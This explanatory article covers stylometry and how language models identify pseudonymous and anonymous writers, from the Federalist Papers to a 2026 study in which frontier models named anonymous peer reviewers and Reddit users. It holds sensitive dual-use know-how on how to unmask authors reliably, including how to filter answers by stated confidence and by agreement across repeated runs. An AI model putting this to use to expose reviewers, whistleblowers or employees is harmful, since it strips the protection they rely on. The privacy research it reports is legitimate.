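# Language models and the unmasking of pseudonymous authors through writing style

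## How can writing style identify an author, and how far did this get before language models?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, and its oldest use is to work out who wrote a text. It works because people who write about the same subject in the same language still differ in small, countable ways, such as how often they use "upon" or where they put their commas. Given enough writing by known authors, a researcher can count these habits and look for the same ones in a text whose author is unknown. Scholars first did this with plays and political essays, and computer scientists later extended it to emails, blogs, product reviews and forum comments.

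Many writers would rather stay unknown. An anonymous author puts no name on a text. A pseudonymous author writes under a lasting name, such as a pen name or a Reddit username, that has no public tie to a real identity. The lasting name lets readers follow the author for years, and it also links a large body of text to one source. Deanonymization means finding the real identity behind anonymous or pseudonymous writing, or another account that belongs to the same person. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) lists some of the people this could harm: academics who review each other's papers, students who post on confession websites, and employees who comment on their company through anonymous channels. It could also harm bloggers and whistleblowers.

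### Three tasks

Authorship attribution means naming the author of a text. The researcher usually starts with writing samples from each member of a candidate pool, the set of people or accounts that might have written the text. The problem is closed-set if the pool is certain to contain the author, and open-set if the author may be missing from it, so that "none of these" can be the right answer.

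Open-world attribution does away with the pool. The author could be anyone, and the answer has to be a name that nobody supplied.

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. It suits cases with a single suspect, but it can also be used for attribution by checking a text against every candidate in turn.

Accuracy figures from these tasks can't be compared directly because the odds of guessing correctly differ. A random guess among five candidates is right 20% of the time, a coin flip is right for half of an evenly balanced set of verification pairs, and a random guess in the open world is essentially never right. The methods in this section all compare a text with writing whose author is known. Language models have recently become able to name some authors without such writing for comparison.

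### Habits that mark a writer

Style is how a writer says something, as distinct from the content, which is what they say. "The vote failed because nobody came" and "Since no one came, the vote failed" have the same content but differ in style. The second uses "since" instead of "because" and "no one" instead of "nobody", and it puts the reason first. Content can also identify an author, sometimes faster. But people often take a pseudonym to write about a different subject, and then only their style carries over.

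The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used the same pair of words to explain the principle in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). He wrote that people use "since" and "because" in different proportions, and that knowing someone's proportion typically yields less than one bit of information about who they are. One bit halves the pool of candidates, and singling out one person among 100,000 takes about 17 halvings. A method therefore needs many such markers and enough text to measure each one.

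The most useful markers are function words, the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words that hold a sentence together, such as "the", "of", "by" and "but". Software that sorts texts by topic usually discards them because they don't indicate the subject, but this makes them useful for identifying authors. Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, explains that writers use them largely without thinking and need them whatever the topic, and that a few hundred are enough, where topic sorting needs several thousand words. Their frequency also helps, since a rare word, however characteristic, appears too unreliably to be of much use, as Nerbonne (2007) points out in *The Exact Analysis of Text*.

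Punctuation and capitalization work in much the same way, and researchers can capture both, along with spelling, by counting character n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive characters. The word "definitely" and the misspelling "definately" each contain eight runs of three letters, and they share five. The shared runs show that the words are similar, which a count of whole words would miss, and the other three record the mistake.

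None of these habits is purely personal. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which the use of four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang concludes that no feature is inherently independent of topic, and that its independence depends on how a method encodes and scores it and on which texts a researcher tests it with. The linguist Jack Grieve accepts that stylometry works but argues that it detects register, the kind of language that suits a situation. In his view, two columnists on one newspaper differ because each has settled into a slightly different way of writing a column. If Grieve is right, a writer who moves from columns to angry forum posts may lose some of the habits that made them identifiable.

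### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays under the shared pseudonym "Publius", urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians broadly agree on who wrote most of the essays, but lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison conflict on 12. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle who wrote those 12 by counting words.

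Hamilton and Madison were hard to tell apart by sentence length, since an earlier count had put their averages at 34.55 and 34.59 words. Individual words separated them better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace avoided words like "war", which an essay about armies will use often no matter who wrote it.

Their method turns each word count into odds. At their usual rates, Hamilton would use "upon" six times in a 2,000-word essay and Madison 0.33 times. If an essay of that length never uses the word, the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, gives that absence a probability of e⁻⁶ for Hamilton, or about 1 in 400, and e⁻⁰·³³ for Madison, or about 7 in 10. The ratio of these probabilities gives odds of nearly 290 to 1 for Madison from a single missing word. Mosteller and Wallace did this for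 30 words and multiplied the results. They put more trust in a different distribution, the negative binomial, which gives more cautious odds because it allows an author's rate to vary between essays. They also reduced the combined odds because multiplying them assumes that words occur independently of one another, which they do not.

The analysis attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1 after the corrections, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1. For most of the others the raw odds ran into the millions. Mosteller and Wallace did not take those odds at face value, because a blunder in the calculations, or one man heavily rewriting the other's draft, is likelier than one in a million. They were surprised that "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also", as a group, did more to distinguish the two men than even "upon".

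The result became the model for the field. Rudman (2012), a persistent critic, argues that many of the 12 essays, and perhaps all of them, were joint work. The enormous odds for Madison over Hamilton don't refute this, because they assume that each essay had a single author. Mosteller and Wallace did consider whether Madison had revised Hamilton's drafts, but thought it unlikely because he would have had to rewrite them very heavily for the word rates to match his own so well.

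Researchers in the following decades were less careful. By the late 1990s they had proposed nearly 1,000 measures of style, according to an estimate Stamatatos reports, and they often tested them on disputed literary works, where nobody could check the answer. One technique, CUSUM, was used in court as expert evidence even though most researchers considered it unreliable.

### Burrows's Delta

In the early 2000s, the literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta, a simpler measure designed for cases with many possible authors. It remains one of the most widely used measures in literary stylometry.

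The calculation starts with the most frequent words in a whole collection of texts; Burrows used 150. For each word, the researcher works out its average rate across the collection and the standard deviation, which expresses how much the rate typically varies from text to text. Each text then gets a standard score, or z-score, for each word:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

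A score of +1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more often than average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts' scores over all n words:

Delta = (|difference for word 1| + … + |difference for word n|) / n

The method attributes the text to the candidate with the smallest Delta. The table shows an invented example with four words and two candidates. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

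| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 64 (+0.5) | 52 (−1.0) | 68 (+1.0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| of | 30 | 4 | 34 (+1.0) | 32 (+0.5) | 30 (0.0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6 (+1.0) | 6.5 (+1.5) | 4 (−1.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| upon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (−1.5) | 0.5 (−1.0) | 2 (+2.0) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
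| **Delta** | | | | | | **0.75** | **1.75** |

Author A is nearer, so Delta picks A. Without standard scores, the differences in raw rates add up to 14.75 for A and 11.75 for B, so B would have been picked, because "the" is so common that its difference outweighs the others. Standard scores put all the words on the same scale. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows that subtracting one score from another cancels the average and leaves the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation. A word that most writers use at about the same rate therefore counts heavily when someone departs from that rate.

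Delta always picks a nearest author, even when the real one is not in the pool. Hoover recounts in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* that Burrows tested this with 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside his set. Delta identified 15 poems correctly, and its scores rightly placed another 15 outside the set. Hoover then tested Delta on prose, with one novel each by 22 American authors as the known texts and 20 other novels to identify. The best settings got 19 right. The exception was a novel by Ellen Glasgow from about ten years after her other two, which suggests that a writer's habits can change in a decade. Hoover found Delta weaker at ruling authors out, since some novels by authors in the pool scored worse than novels by outsiders.

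These conditions were also favorable, with samples of around 25,000 words of narration. In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon worked out the assumptions behind the measure and concluded that it should be used only to compare texts of one well-defined type. Posts under an online pseudonym rarely add up to that much text or belong to a single type. Most attribution systems today are classifiers that learn from labeled examples, and scholars use Delta mainly to explore literary collections.

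### Precision, recall and abstention

A method should be able to abstain, or name nobody, when the evidence is thin or the author may not be among the candidates. Judging such a method requires both precision, the share of the names it gives that are right, and recall, the share of findable authors it names correctly.

Suppose a researcher has 100 anonymous texts, and the authors of 80 of them are in the pool of candidates. A program that always gives a name gets 40 right, so its precision is 40/100, or 40%, and its recall is 40/80, or 50%. The researcher then sets it to answer only when one candidate matches much better than the rest. It now gives 30 names, of which 24 are right, so precision rises to 24/30, or 80%, while recall falls to 24/80, or 30%. The program names the wrong person six times instead of 60, and anyone using it has good reason to believe the names it gives.

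### A hundred thousand blogs

Until about 2010, nearly all of this research dealt with at most a few hundred candidate authors, so a pseudonymous blogger could reasonably assume that there were too many bloggers to search through. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tested that assumption on 100,000 blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012).

The researchers removed a few posts from a blog, typically three, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank all the blogs by how likely each was to be the source. The program converted every post into about 1,200 numbers, including the frequencies of function words, the share of words in capitals, the number of words that occur only once, and measures of grammatical structure. To exclude content, they removed signatures and markup and left out topical words.

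The top guess was right in about 20% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 by chance. The right blog was among the top 20 guesses in about 35% of cases, and a human investigator can check a list of 20 by hand, using everything the program ignored, such as subject, location or login times. The average blog offered about 20 posts for comparison, and accuracy rose to between 30% and 35% when there were 40 to 50.

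Letting the program answer only when it was confident made the biggest difference, raising precision from 20% to over 80% while halving recall. Across the whole collection, it would answer for roughly 12,500 blogs and get about 10,000 right, a tenth of the total. The people who write those blogs would have no obvious way of knowing that they could be identified.

In this test, though, the anonymous posts came from the same blog as the known ones. For a more realistic test, the researchers used Google profiles that listed more than one blog to find about 2,000 pairs by the same person, then tried to identify one blog of a pair from the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%. When the method could decline to guess, precision passed 50%, again with recall halved. Accuracy can drop even more when the texts come from different platforms. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* found that leading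 methods were right 83.5% of the time within one kind of site and 34.3% across different kinds, although adjustments raised the second figure to as much as 70%. Narayanan also noted that deliberately changing one's style seemed to be enough to defeat the 2012 method.

### Learned style embeddings

In all of these studies, a person decided what to count. Later methods left that decision to a neural network, which turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. A style embedding is meant to place texts by the same author close together.

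Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained such a network on comments by a million Reddit users. It takes short excerpts from up to 16 of a person's comments and condenses them into 512 numbers. At each training step the researchers fed it 256 collections of comments, two from each of 128 users. For a collection i and its partner j by the same user, training increases

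log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

where z is the embedding scaled to length 1, zᵢ·zⱼ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, the sum runs over all 255 other collections, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the contrast. The fraction grows when partners move together and strangers move apart. Nothing in the formula mentions function words or commas. The network is free to use whatever makes one person's comments resemble each other.

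The practical gain was that such a network can embed people it has never seen. The blog study's program had to learn a description of every candidate, whereas here a researcher embeds the unknown text and the candidates' texts and looks for the nearest. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured how often the right author came among the nearest eight. They repeated the training with Amazon reviews and with fan fiction, and tested each network on all three kinds of text:

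| Training text | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

The network trained on Amazon reviews scored an impressive 82.5% on Amazon, with some 35,000 reviewers in the test, but only 23.7% on Reddit, which shows that much of what it had learned was specific to Amazon. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this at least partly to subject matter. A simple comparison of vocabulary, which mostly reflects topic, already found 31.6% of the Amazon reviewers but only 10.3% of the Reddit users. A network trained on reviews can therefore identify many reviewers by the kind of product they always review, such as fishing gear. Reddit users write about a wider range of topics, so a network trained on their posts has to rely on features that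 stay constant across topics. The size of the Reddit collection also helped. When trained on 100,000 users instead of a million, the Reddit network scored 36.7% on fan fiction, only marginally better than the Amazon network.

The researchers tried hiding random pieces of the Amazon reviews during training to make the network less dependent on their vocabulary, but this improved results on Reddit by less than three points. They concluded that these networks do not in general capture universal features of authorship, the goal named in the paper's title. A later study of the same kind of network, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), acknowledges that fully separating style from topic may be impossible. This is only partly good news for pseudonymous writers, because a searcher can use a correct match whether it came from punctuation or from a topic such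 as fishing gear.

### How a language model comes to know a writer's habits

A language model is also a neural network, but it isn't explicitly trained to identify authors. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Web text often carries a byline or a username. Parameters that link a username to its owner's pet phrases, punctuation and favorite subjects will predict that person's next comment slightly better, so training tends to preserve the link, whether or not the model could recite any single comment. Training has far more chances to strengthen this link for someone with thousands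 of comments than for someone with three. Developers don't disclose their training texts, so outside researchers can only estimate how much of someone's writing was included, an amount known as exposure. Consistent with this explanation, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that recent models are far better at naming writers whose work they have probably seen a lot of.

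## Can a model name the author of a single text from memory?

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's newly released language model Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words she had never published, taken from the start of a column about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*. OpenAI's ChatGPT attributed the same words to the political writer Matthew Yglesias, and Google's Gemini to the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had been running this test on new models for some time, usually with about 1,000 words. In a post that SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reproduces, she wrote that the models "generally give flattering wrong answers".

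The column was unpublished, so no model could have memorized it. To name Piper correctly, a model had to rely on the text and whatever it had learned about her in training, and she has written a great deal online under her own name. Naming an author "from memory" therefore means identifying the writer of a text that was not in the training data, when the writer's other work was.

Another possible explanation was that the chat app had passed Piper's name to the model. She had used a private mode with no stored information about her. She then asked a friend to run the test on his computer, and she repeated it through the API, which programmers use to connect to the model without the app. The answer was the same each time.

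A political column already narrows the list of likely authors, so Piper moved on to other genres. Opus 4.7 named her from a school progress report about a child's writing, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed two other essayists. Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT both named her from a film review, a genre she had never published in. Opus 4.7 needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to recognize her. Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT also named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, although she concedes that its subject, competitive debating, may have identified her.

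Piper's test failed on friends who publish little under their real names. When she entered messages that one friend had written in a private chat channel, Opus 4.7 named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She thinks this is because friends pick up each other's habits of style. A reader who commented on the article suggested instead that a model may lean towards Piper's name whenever somebody asks it to guess an author, because she is publicly known for asking models to do this. Her test can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the reader's theory would also make some of the correct answers less impressive.

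### Other writers try it

Several people repeated the experiment within days. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) tried two passages from unpublished blog posts and an email about the fans at a dance hall. Opus 4.7 named him every time, as did the current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. None of the three models recognized him in four college application drafts from 2003. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who shortened her texts to find how few words Opus 4.7 needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years before, but only 124 words of her eulogy for her mother.

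These people all have long public records. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities, but Opus 4.7 named him too, from two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. He had written them the day before and had hardly ever mentioned the sport online. But in a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reported that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and had not named him once, and that people who repeated his original test had very different success rates.

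Because a model's answers can vary this much between attempts, a single attempt is weak evidence. For *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages he had written to friends, translated from Finnish, and ran the same request 30 times. The model named him correctly 12 times and once gave his surname with the wrong first name. The other 17 times it named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer on the web forum LessWrong. The content of the messages narrowed the likely authors considerably, because they were about testing language models and mentioned a list of Finns. On three longer texts, Opus 4.7 named Järviniemi consistently, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, named him once in 18 attempts.

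Järviniemi also noticed that, given a nearly empty sentence about a topic that came up in a conversation with the writer's mother, the model most often named Scott Alexander. Opus 4.7 seems to favor writers from the circle around LessWrong, and several of the people who reported successes are in or near that circle. They also chose which texts to test, and people the model fails to name have less reason to post about it. The anecdotes show that a model can name the author of a single text from memory, but not how often it does.

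### A test with 18,677 texts

In November 2026, Desai and colleagues measured how often newer models could name the author of a single text from memory. Each request contained one text and the same instructions. The model had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. It had to return a name, or a username for Reddit comments, with a list of observations about the text and a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, so a model could not do well by answering only the easy cases.

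The researchers used APIs for nearly everything. An early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shown that Piper was right to check for leaks of account information. The model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

Less obviously, a model trained on a copy of the text that names its author may answer correctly from recall alone. The researchers therefore used only texts that were private or very recent.

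The private texts are peer reviews, in which researchers judge each other's papers, usually without the papers' authors learning who wrote them. The larger set has 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors and a program co-chair of that conference, ran this part alone so that his colleagues never had access to the reviews. The smaller set has 398 reviews that four of the study's authors and two doctoral students wrote between 2015 and 2026 and agreed to contribute. In both sets, the link between review and reviewer had never been public.

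The recent texts fall into four groups:

- 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals, 90 of them from *Nature* and its sister journals
- 120 papers on language processing, posted to the preprint server arXiv over four days in October 2026
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, mostly from literary magazines
- 1,258 Reddit comments, each with at least 200 words of the user's own

All of them appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release date is a stricter threshold than the announced "knowledge cutoff", since developers keep training a model after that cutoff. The safeguard is a little weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, which has a stated cutoff of June 2026 but came out in November, about ten days after the researchers finished collecting. The private reviews don't depend on dates, and Fable 5.2 had the best results there too.

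Before sending a text to a model, the researchers removed bylines, affiliations, biographical notes and similar details. They left out Reddit comments that contained any form of the username. They kept citations in papers and reviews, including self-citations, which are an obvious clue in the minority of texts that have them.

This table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author:

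| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
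| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are Anthropic's models, Argon is Google's and Sol is OpenAI's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model with publicly downloadable parameters, did poorly in every row. Fable 5.2 led in every row, but the comparison is not quite even because the researchers used each model's default amount of reasoning, which was higher for Fable 5.2 than for Opus 5.5, Argon and Sol. The ranking of the other models varied with the kind of text. Sol came second on stories but fell far behind Anthropic's and Google's models on Reddit comments, so one model may be able to name a person whom another can't.

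### Anonymous reviewers

The ICML figure is the most informative in the table because it covers thousands of reviewers who really were anonymous to the authors they judged. The model had to connect a review with a real name that it could have learned mainly from other kinds of writing, such as the reviewer's papers. Guessing at random from a list of the 3,342 reviewers would succeed about once in 3,000 tries, and the model had no such list.

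Desai and colleagues scored these reviews a little leniently, accepting an initial for a first name or a missing middle name. Under the exact matching they used for the other texts, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. They checked the additional matches that lenient scoring allowed and found few false ones, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

The result may not apply to everyone who writes anonymously. ICML reviewers are machine learning researchers, so much of their writing and many of their talks are online. They also wrote these reviews in 2020, before chatbots could draft them, and have had six years since then to publish more. The result is still bad news for the reviewers, who had no reason to disguise their writing from a program that did not yet exist and can't take the reviews back.

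The 398 contributed reviews come from only six people, so a model's overall accuracy on them mostly reflects how well it can identify those six in particular. The set is more useful for comparing kinds of review. Fable 5.2 named the correct author for 68% of the standard reviews and 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter texts in which a senior reviewer summarizes the other reviews. Two of the six wrote all the meta-reviews. Fable 5.2 named each of the six correctly at least once.

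Someone trying to find out who rejected a paper can use more than the text of the review. Conferences such as ICML publish the names of their reviewers without revealing who handled which paper. Desai and colleagues gave the models no such list, so their 55% is for the harder, open-world task. Given the list, a model might also identify some reviewers it couldn't name unaided, so the risk to a conference reviewer may be higher than 55%.

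Fable 5.2 did worse on the signed journal reviews, naming the right reviewer only 21% of the time, in large part because many reviewers had used AI. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labeled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the other 789. For reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, the figure was 78%, but there were at most 90 of them. Such journals also tend to recruit prominent experts, while the other journals' reviewers included many lesser-known researchers.

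### Papers, stories and Reddit comments

Papers were easier for the model because naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct. Fable 5.2 named an author for 46% of papers, and for 57% once the researchers excluded papers that Pangram labeled as AI-generated. Someone who follows a field can often guess who wrote a paper from its topic alone, so these results are weaker evidence than the review results that the model recognizes a person's writing.

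Fable 5.2 was much better at naming famous fiction writers than obscure ones. It correctly attributed all 15 stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but only 4% of those by authors with no profile there. Its overall score of 32% therefore depends on the mix of authors, and would have been higher or lower if the researchers had picked other magazines.

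On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the correct username, which can be a long-held pseudonym, for 31% of comments. The rate varied widely between subreddits, Reddit's themed forums. It was 79% in r/cpp, which is about the programming language C++, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, but 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more on programming forums because they want their models to write good code. If so, how easily a model can identify a forum's users may depend on commercial decisions that have nothing to do with them.

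In the Reddit test, the model had only to restore usernames that were already public, and a correct username does not by itself reveal who the person is. It would be more worrying if a model could connect someone's throwaway account with their main one. People often open a throwaway account to write about something else, perhaps in a different tone. The Reddit test did not cover this, because it used ordinary comments that people wrote under their usual names in forums of their choice. Narayanan and colleagues lost about two fifths of their accuracy when they moved from posts on one blog to posts on two blogs by the same person. It is hard to say whether a language model would lose as much, but 31% is probably too high an estimate for someone who keeps two accounts apart.

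The figure is also an average over comments, which gives more weight to active users, who are easier to name. Averaged over people, it drops to 24%. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once, along with 29% of the fiction authors and 22% of the journal reviewers. The selection also favored the model, since the researchers looked for forums with long posts and used only comments of 200 words or more. Most Reddit users write far less than that, and nothing in the study suggests that a model could name someone who has published almost nothing.

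### When a model is confident

A tool that names the right person 27% of the time, which is Fable 5.2's average over all the recent texts, sounds too unreliable to act on. That changes if its user can tell the good answers from the bad ones. The confidence that each model had to state with its answer makes this possible to a surprising extent. All the figures below are percentages, for the recent texts only:

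| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct overall | Answers with stated confidence of 25% or more | Correct among those | Wrong with stated confidence of 80% or more, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 76.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3 | 14.8 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 52.2 | 1.3 |
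| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8 | 5.4 | 72.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Given 1,000 texts, Fable 5.2 would name about 270 authors correctly. It would state a confidence of at least 25% for 250 of its answers, and about 217 of those would be right, compared with about 53 of the other 750. Ignoring every answer below 25% would therefore raise precision from 27% to 87% and keep four fifths of the correct names. In the blog study, a similar gain in precision meant losing half of the correct names.

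The models' stated confidence levels are not strictly probabilities. Fable 5.2's are too low, since its answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more were right far more often than that cutoff implies. DeepSeek's are nearly useless, since its stated confidence averaged 43% but only 5% of its answers were right. Users need to know how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy before relying on that confidence.

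At the 25% confidence cutoff, about 13 of every 100 answers from the strongest model would be wrong, so Desai and colleagues are too generous in concluding that someone relying on its confident answers would be right almost every time. If a wrong answer is a real person's name, an employer or an angry author may blame somebody who had nothing to do with the text. Confident mistakes are rarer at a stricter cutoff, and Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more in only three of every 1,000 answers.

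The 87% also depends on the mix of texts. The study's recent texts include writing by famous novelists, prominent scientists and very active Reddit users, who account for many of the correct answers. A company's anonymous staff survey might include nobody the model could recognize. The few confident answers it gave could then all be wrong, and a reader would have no way to tell.

### Asking the same question five times

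Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Järviniemi's 30 runs showed how much this can matter for a single text. To see whether it affects the overall results, Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 attribute the Reddit comments five times. Accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. They also ran two other models three times each on a mixed sample of 200 texts. Argon's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point, and Opus 5.5's ranged from 21.6% to 25.6%.

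The individual answers were much less stable than those totals. Of the 1,240 comments for which Fable 5.2 gave a valid answer every time, only 404 (about a third) received the same username in all five runs. For most of the others, the model gave different wrong names. It was wrong all five times on 63% of the comments, right all five times on 25%, and right in only some of the runs on the remaining 12%. One failed attempt offers the users who wrote that last group of comments little protection, since another run may succeed.

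Agreement between runs, like stated confidence, is a sign that an answer is correct. In 404 cases, Fable 5.2 gave the same username five times. That username was right in 310 of them (77%) and wrong in the other 94.

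## Do models recognize the style or the subject matter?

A language model could name an author from the way a text is written or from what it is about. A nurse who blogs under her own name about hospital staffing can keep that subject off a pseudonymous account, but she will find it much harder to drop the phrasing and punctuation she has used for 20 years. Avoiding the subject protects her fairly well if models mostly match subject matter, but hardly helps if they mostly match style.

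Whether a model recognizes the style or the subject matter also affects how far to trust its answer. Suppose 40 people work on a narrow problem and a model attributes an anonymous text about it to one of them. If the model relied only on the subject, the evidence fits the other 39 just as well.

### From keywords to the full text

Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could name a paper's author just from knowing who works on the topic. They took 34 new papers on language processing that Pangram had labeled as human-written, and gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract. They asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem, and told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. Then they gave it the full main text and asked for two names again, this time of who wrote the paper. Naming any co-author counted as correct.

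| Input | Senior name was an author | Either name was an author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 9% | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 41% | 53% |
| Full main text | 65% | 76% |

The last column corresponds to 4 papers for keywords, 18 for the abstract and 26 for the full text. Desai and colleagues conclude that a model needs the full text, and not just the topic, to name a paper's authors. But the abstract alone was enough for 18 of the 26, and going from keywords to abstract added 14 papers, while going from abstract to full text added 8. An abstract describes a specific method and result, which may point to the one group that has worked on them for years. It is also a sample of the authors' prose, so a test meant to measure topic alone also includes some style.

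The full text adds more of both style and subject matter. It contains citations and describes the datasets and methods a group often uses. The eight additional identifications could therefore be due to style, extra content, or simply the change of question from "who works on this?" to "who wrote this?"

Peer reviews allow a cleaner comparison because the reviewer didn't write the abstract. Using only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 2.0% of the 789 signed journal reviews that Pangram did not label as AI-generated. With the review itself, it named the reviewer for 28.4%. Guessing who would be a natural reviewer for a paper therefore explains very little of the models' success. However, reviews also have content of their own, such as the flaws a reviewer looks for and the literature they think is missing.

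### Reviewers who cite themselves

The literature that a reviewer says is missing is sometimes the reviewer's own. Of the 1,559 signed journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's work. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest, so about 7% of the reviews accounted for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. The gap was smaller for papers, at 72% with self-citations and 42% without.

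The 17% shows that models can identify reviewers without this clue, and the figure would be higher without AI-written reviews. Argon, for example, identified 12.5% of the reviewers who did not cite themselves, but 24.6% after the researchers excluded reviews that Pangram labeled as AI-generated.

The gap between 80% and 17% probably overstates the effect of the citations. Reviewers who cite their own papers have relevant papers to cite, so the model may be able to identify them more easily even without the citations. Deleting the citations from the same 106 reviews and rerunning the model would measure the effect directly, but Desai and colleagues don't report doing this.

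### Can the explanations be believed?

The observations that accompanied Fable 5.2's answers tended to mention both style and content. When it correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, the reason given was "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, the explanation was that the argument about economic growth and wellbeing narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and that British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of them.

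Desai and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the explanations for 5,000 ICML reviews by the kinds of evidence they mentioned. Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier work or technical reasoning. It was right less often when the explanation mentioned the structure of the review (a correlation of −0.36), or only described the writer as a researcher or an anonymous reviewer.

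This seems to favor content over style, but the generic evidence may be a result of failing to recognize the author rather than the cause. A model that can't identify a review's author still has to list observations, and it can always describe the format.

Piper doesn't believe the models' explanations. When Opus 4.7 named her as the author of a film review, its reason was that effective altruists, members of a movement for evidence-based charity, famously love the film, which she doubts. ChatGPT's explanation for her college application essay was that it was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. She thinks the models pick up tics in prose but can't describe them, and that the reasons they give are "manufactured after the fact."

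A fact-check by Desai and colleagues seems to contradict her. They used Argon to search 20,000 explanations, written by four models other than Fable 5.2, for claims that could be checked against outside sources. Argon found 8,448 such claims, or 0.42 per explanation. It then checked 5,477 of them with Google Search and found support for 5,192, which is 95.9% of those it could assess. Argon was one of the four models, so it was partly checking its own work.

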